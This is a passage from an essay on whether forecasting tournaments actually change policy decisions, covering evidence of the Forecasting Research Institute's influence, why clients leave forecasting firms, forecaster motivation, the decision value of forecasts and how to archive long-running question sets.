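Outsiders can check part of this reply.

| Claim | Public evidence | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Major reports for policymakers cite the institute's work | The citations | Whether any reader decided differently |
| The XPT, its 2022 tournament, helped to prompt a call for better AI benchmarks | The funder's announcement cites the tournament | Whether the funder would have issued the call anyway |
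| Forecasts informed AI companies' capability policies | The institute's statement | Which policies, and what changed |
| Advice reached senior national security officials | The institute's statement | What they did with it |

The benchmark case is the most detailed. XPT participants expected AI to reach top scores on most existing tests within a few years, and their disagreements about AI's wider effects did not depend on those scores. That was a good reason to pay for better tests. Open Philanthropy made the decision, but it already funded forecasting and its grantmakers routinely forecast the results of their own grants, so its willingness to use a forecast is little evidence of how a sceptical minister would respond.

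Forecasts that influence decisions can also make them worse. A critic of the institute's reply objected that its advice could have worsened companies' policies, because the XPT's superforecasters thought human extinction from AI very unlikely, with a median estimate of 0.38% by 2100. Nobody can score that estimate yet, but the same group gave AI a 2.3% chance of the mathematics result it achieved in 2025. A company that had planned its safeguards around the group's view of AI progress would have prepared too late.

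Outsiders cannot assess the institute's private evidence, though it may be as strong as the institute believes. The institute could let an independent reviewer examine a random sample of its claimed successes under a confidentiality agreement and publish the share that held up. Random sampling matters because an organisation will naturally put forward its best cases. Outsiders can also talk to the users directly. *The Challenge of Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) drew on the help of government officials for its case study of crowdsourcing in the US intelligence agencies.

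### Why clients leave

Adam Siegel founded the forecasting companies Inkling Markets in 2006 and Cultivate Labs in 2014. He says they have together worked with more than 150 companies, government agencies and think tanks. By his account, clients cancelled because too few employees took part or because leaders didn't use the results, never because the software was inadequate or the forecasts were inaccurate. He blames office politics, since acting on an unwelcome forecast can mean admitting a mistake or giving up some control.

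Siegel also defends the money spent on reaching the US government, arguing that a supplier may need former senior officials just to get a meeting and that contracting then takes months or proves impossible. On this view, $8 million buys less access than it seems to.

Siegel has a commercial interest in this explanation because it implies his products weren't at fault. Customers often give a supplier a polite reason for leaving, and he hasn't said how many gave each reason. His company has also moved towards the remedy he recommends, which is to place live forecasts inside a broader analysis.

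Some of what he says has independent support. The Federation of American Scientists notes that earlier IARPA tournaments struggled to get leaders to encourage busy analysts to take part.

An accurate crowd may also lack credibility with officials. The Forecasting Research Institute's chief executive says officials tend to rely on recognised experts, whose forecasts are easier to cite in a government report.

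### Does visible use keep people forecasting?

Siegel thinks the two reasons for cancelling are connected, because employees have little reason to forecast if their leaders show no interest. The connection is plausible inside a company, where forecasting takes time from work that a manager will notice. It is less obvious for volunteers, many of whom forecast on public sites without expecting anyone to act on their forecasts.

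An organiser of the Forecasting for Policy project, which collected forecasts for public institutions, reported that forecasters definitely cared who would use their predictions and to what effect. But turnout and accuracy varied little between questions, except for a few that the organisers considered badly designed. After interviewing the top forecasters, the organiser concluded that people mainly need to believe that an institution is listening at all. Once they do, making a particular question more relevant may not bring in many more forecasts.

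That conclusion relies on people who stayed and did well. Those who left early might have said that nobody seemed to be listening. The project also had institutional partners throughout, so it could not compare its turnout with that of a similar tournament without an official audience.

Evidence from RAND's platform is also inconclusive. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Apply to be an RFI Pro Forecaster* listed contributing to government decisions among the benefits of joining, yet the number of forecasts fell by about a quarter in 2024. The platform had also cut its Pro group from 86 people in 2022 to 50. If the cut came in 2024 and the 36 missing Pros would each have made about 230 forecasts, as in 2022, the cut would explain roughly 8,300 of the 10,300-forecast drop. It could therefore have hidden any benefit from closer contact with policymakers.

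An organiser could test the idea by naming the client on a random half of the questions that officials had commissioned. Suppose there are 40 such questions, with an average of 50 forecasts each and a standard deviation of 20. The standard error of the difference between the two halves would be

20 × √(1/20 + 1/20) ≈ 6.3 forecasts.

Naming the client would have to bring in about 13 more forecasts per question, a rise of a quarter, for the organiser to clearly distinguish the effect from chance. The test would also not detect any general rise in morale from knowing that some clients exist, so the organiser should track how many people return the following season.

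### Agreeing on the decision first

A forecast has practical value to an official only if some possible result would change their choice. Suppose a regulator can spend $10 million on a safeguard that would prevent an accident costing $100 million. Spending the money makes sense if the chance of the accident is above 10%. The regulator currently believes the chance is 8%, so it doesn't buy the safeguard.

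Now suppose a reliable forecasting panel has a one-in-four chance of reporting 20% and a three-in-four chance of reporting 4%. If it reports 4%, the regulator still does nothing. If it reports 20%, the regulator spends $10 million to avoid an expected loss of $20 million. The forecast is therefore worth, on average,

0.25 × ($20 million − $10 million) = $2.5 million.

If the regulator would follow an unwelcome forecast only one time in five, the value would fall to $500,000. If the panel could only report 6% or 9%, the value would be zero, however accurate the panel was, because neither forecast would change the decision.

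Before writing a question, the organiser should find out who will make the decision, when, and what result would change it. The Federation of American Scientists recommends involving decision-makers in writing the questions. Siegel goes further and wants leaders to agree in advance how a forecast will affect a decision. For example, an AI safety agency might agree to hire more cybersecurity testers in March if the forecast gives more than a 40% chance that a new model will pass a certain hacking test by December.

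Without guidance, officials may choose questions that don't suit a tournament. The Forecasting for Policy organisers had to manage their partners actively because otherwise nearly every question would have been long-term. As a compromise, organisers can pair each long-term question with one that will resolve before the official has to decide.

A known threshold can also tempt people to manipulate the forecast. Someone who wants the agency to hire more testers could report 60% when they believe 35%. The organiser can tell forecasters what the decision is about but withhold the threshold until the forecast closes. The official can also use the threshold to trigger a formal review, so that a doubtful forecast doesn't automatically commit public money.

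### Telling forecasters what happened

For each commissioned question, the organiser should record who received the forecast, what they had planned to do before they saw it, and what they did afterwards. The organiser should record the plan before delivering the forecast, because officials may later believe they had always intended to do what they did. Over time, these records would provide much of the evidence that was missing from the 2026 dispute.

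Members should receive a version of the record of how officials used their forecasts, including the cases in which officials ignored them. When the details are secret, the organiser can still say that an agency read the forecast before a decision and chose not to follow it. If the organiser reported only successes, members would eventually trust it less, because they are good at spotting selective evidence.

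### Money and records that outlast the platform

The INFER and RAND grants each lasted two years, while AI panels routinely ask about 2030, 2040 and beyond. Few funders will promise to run a panel for 14 years, but keeping its questions alive costs much less than running it. Suppose an organiser has 100 questions that resolve in 2040, each costing $200 to resolve, and needs $5,000 a year for hosting and upkeep. With a 3% annual return after inflation, the sum to set aside today is about

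$56,500 for upkeep + $13,200 for resolving the questions ≈ $70,000.

That is about 2% of the gift that supported RAND's platform. It excludes accuracy prizes, which would need their own reserve. The costs are illustrative, but an organiser could include such a sum in the first grant application, when a funder is most willing to listen. The Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, which makes forecasting software, took a similar precaution in 2026. It stopped developing new tools but had enough money committed to maintain its main ones for at least four years.

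The organiser also needs members' permission to pass on their work. If members agree at registration to the release of their forecasts and reasoning without their names, a closing platform can publish the full record or give it to a university library. If the platform waits until it closes to ask, many members will have left and won't reply. The archive should include unresolved questions, the exact rules for resolving them, and the name of an organisation that has agreed to do so.

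When a new host takes over a working platform, the old and new managers should agree on which questions will continue unchanged. They should also record which members came from the old pool and which joined through the new host. If a forecast jumps in the month of the handover, users can then check whether the original members changed their minds.
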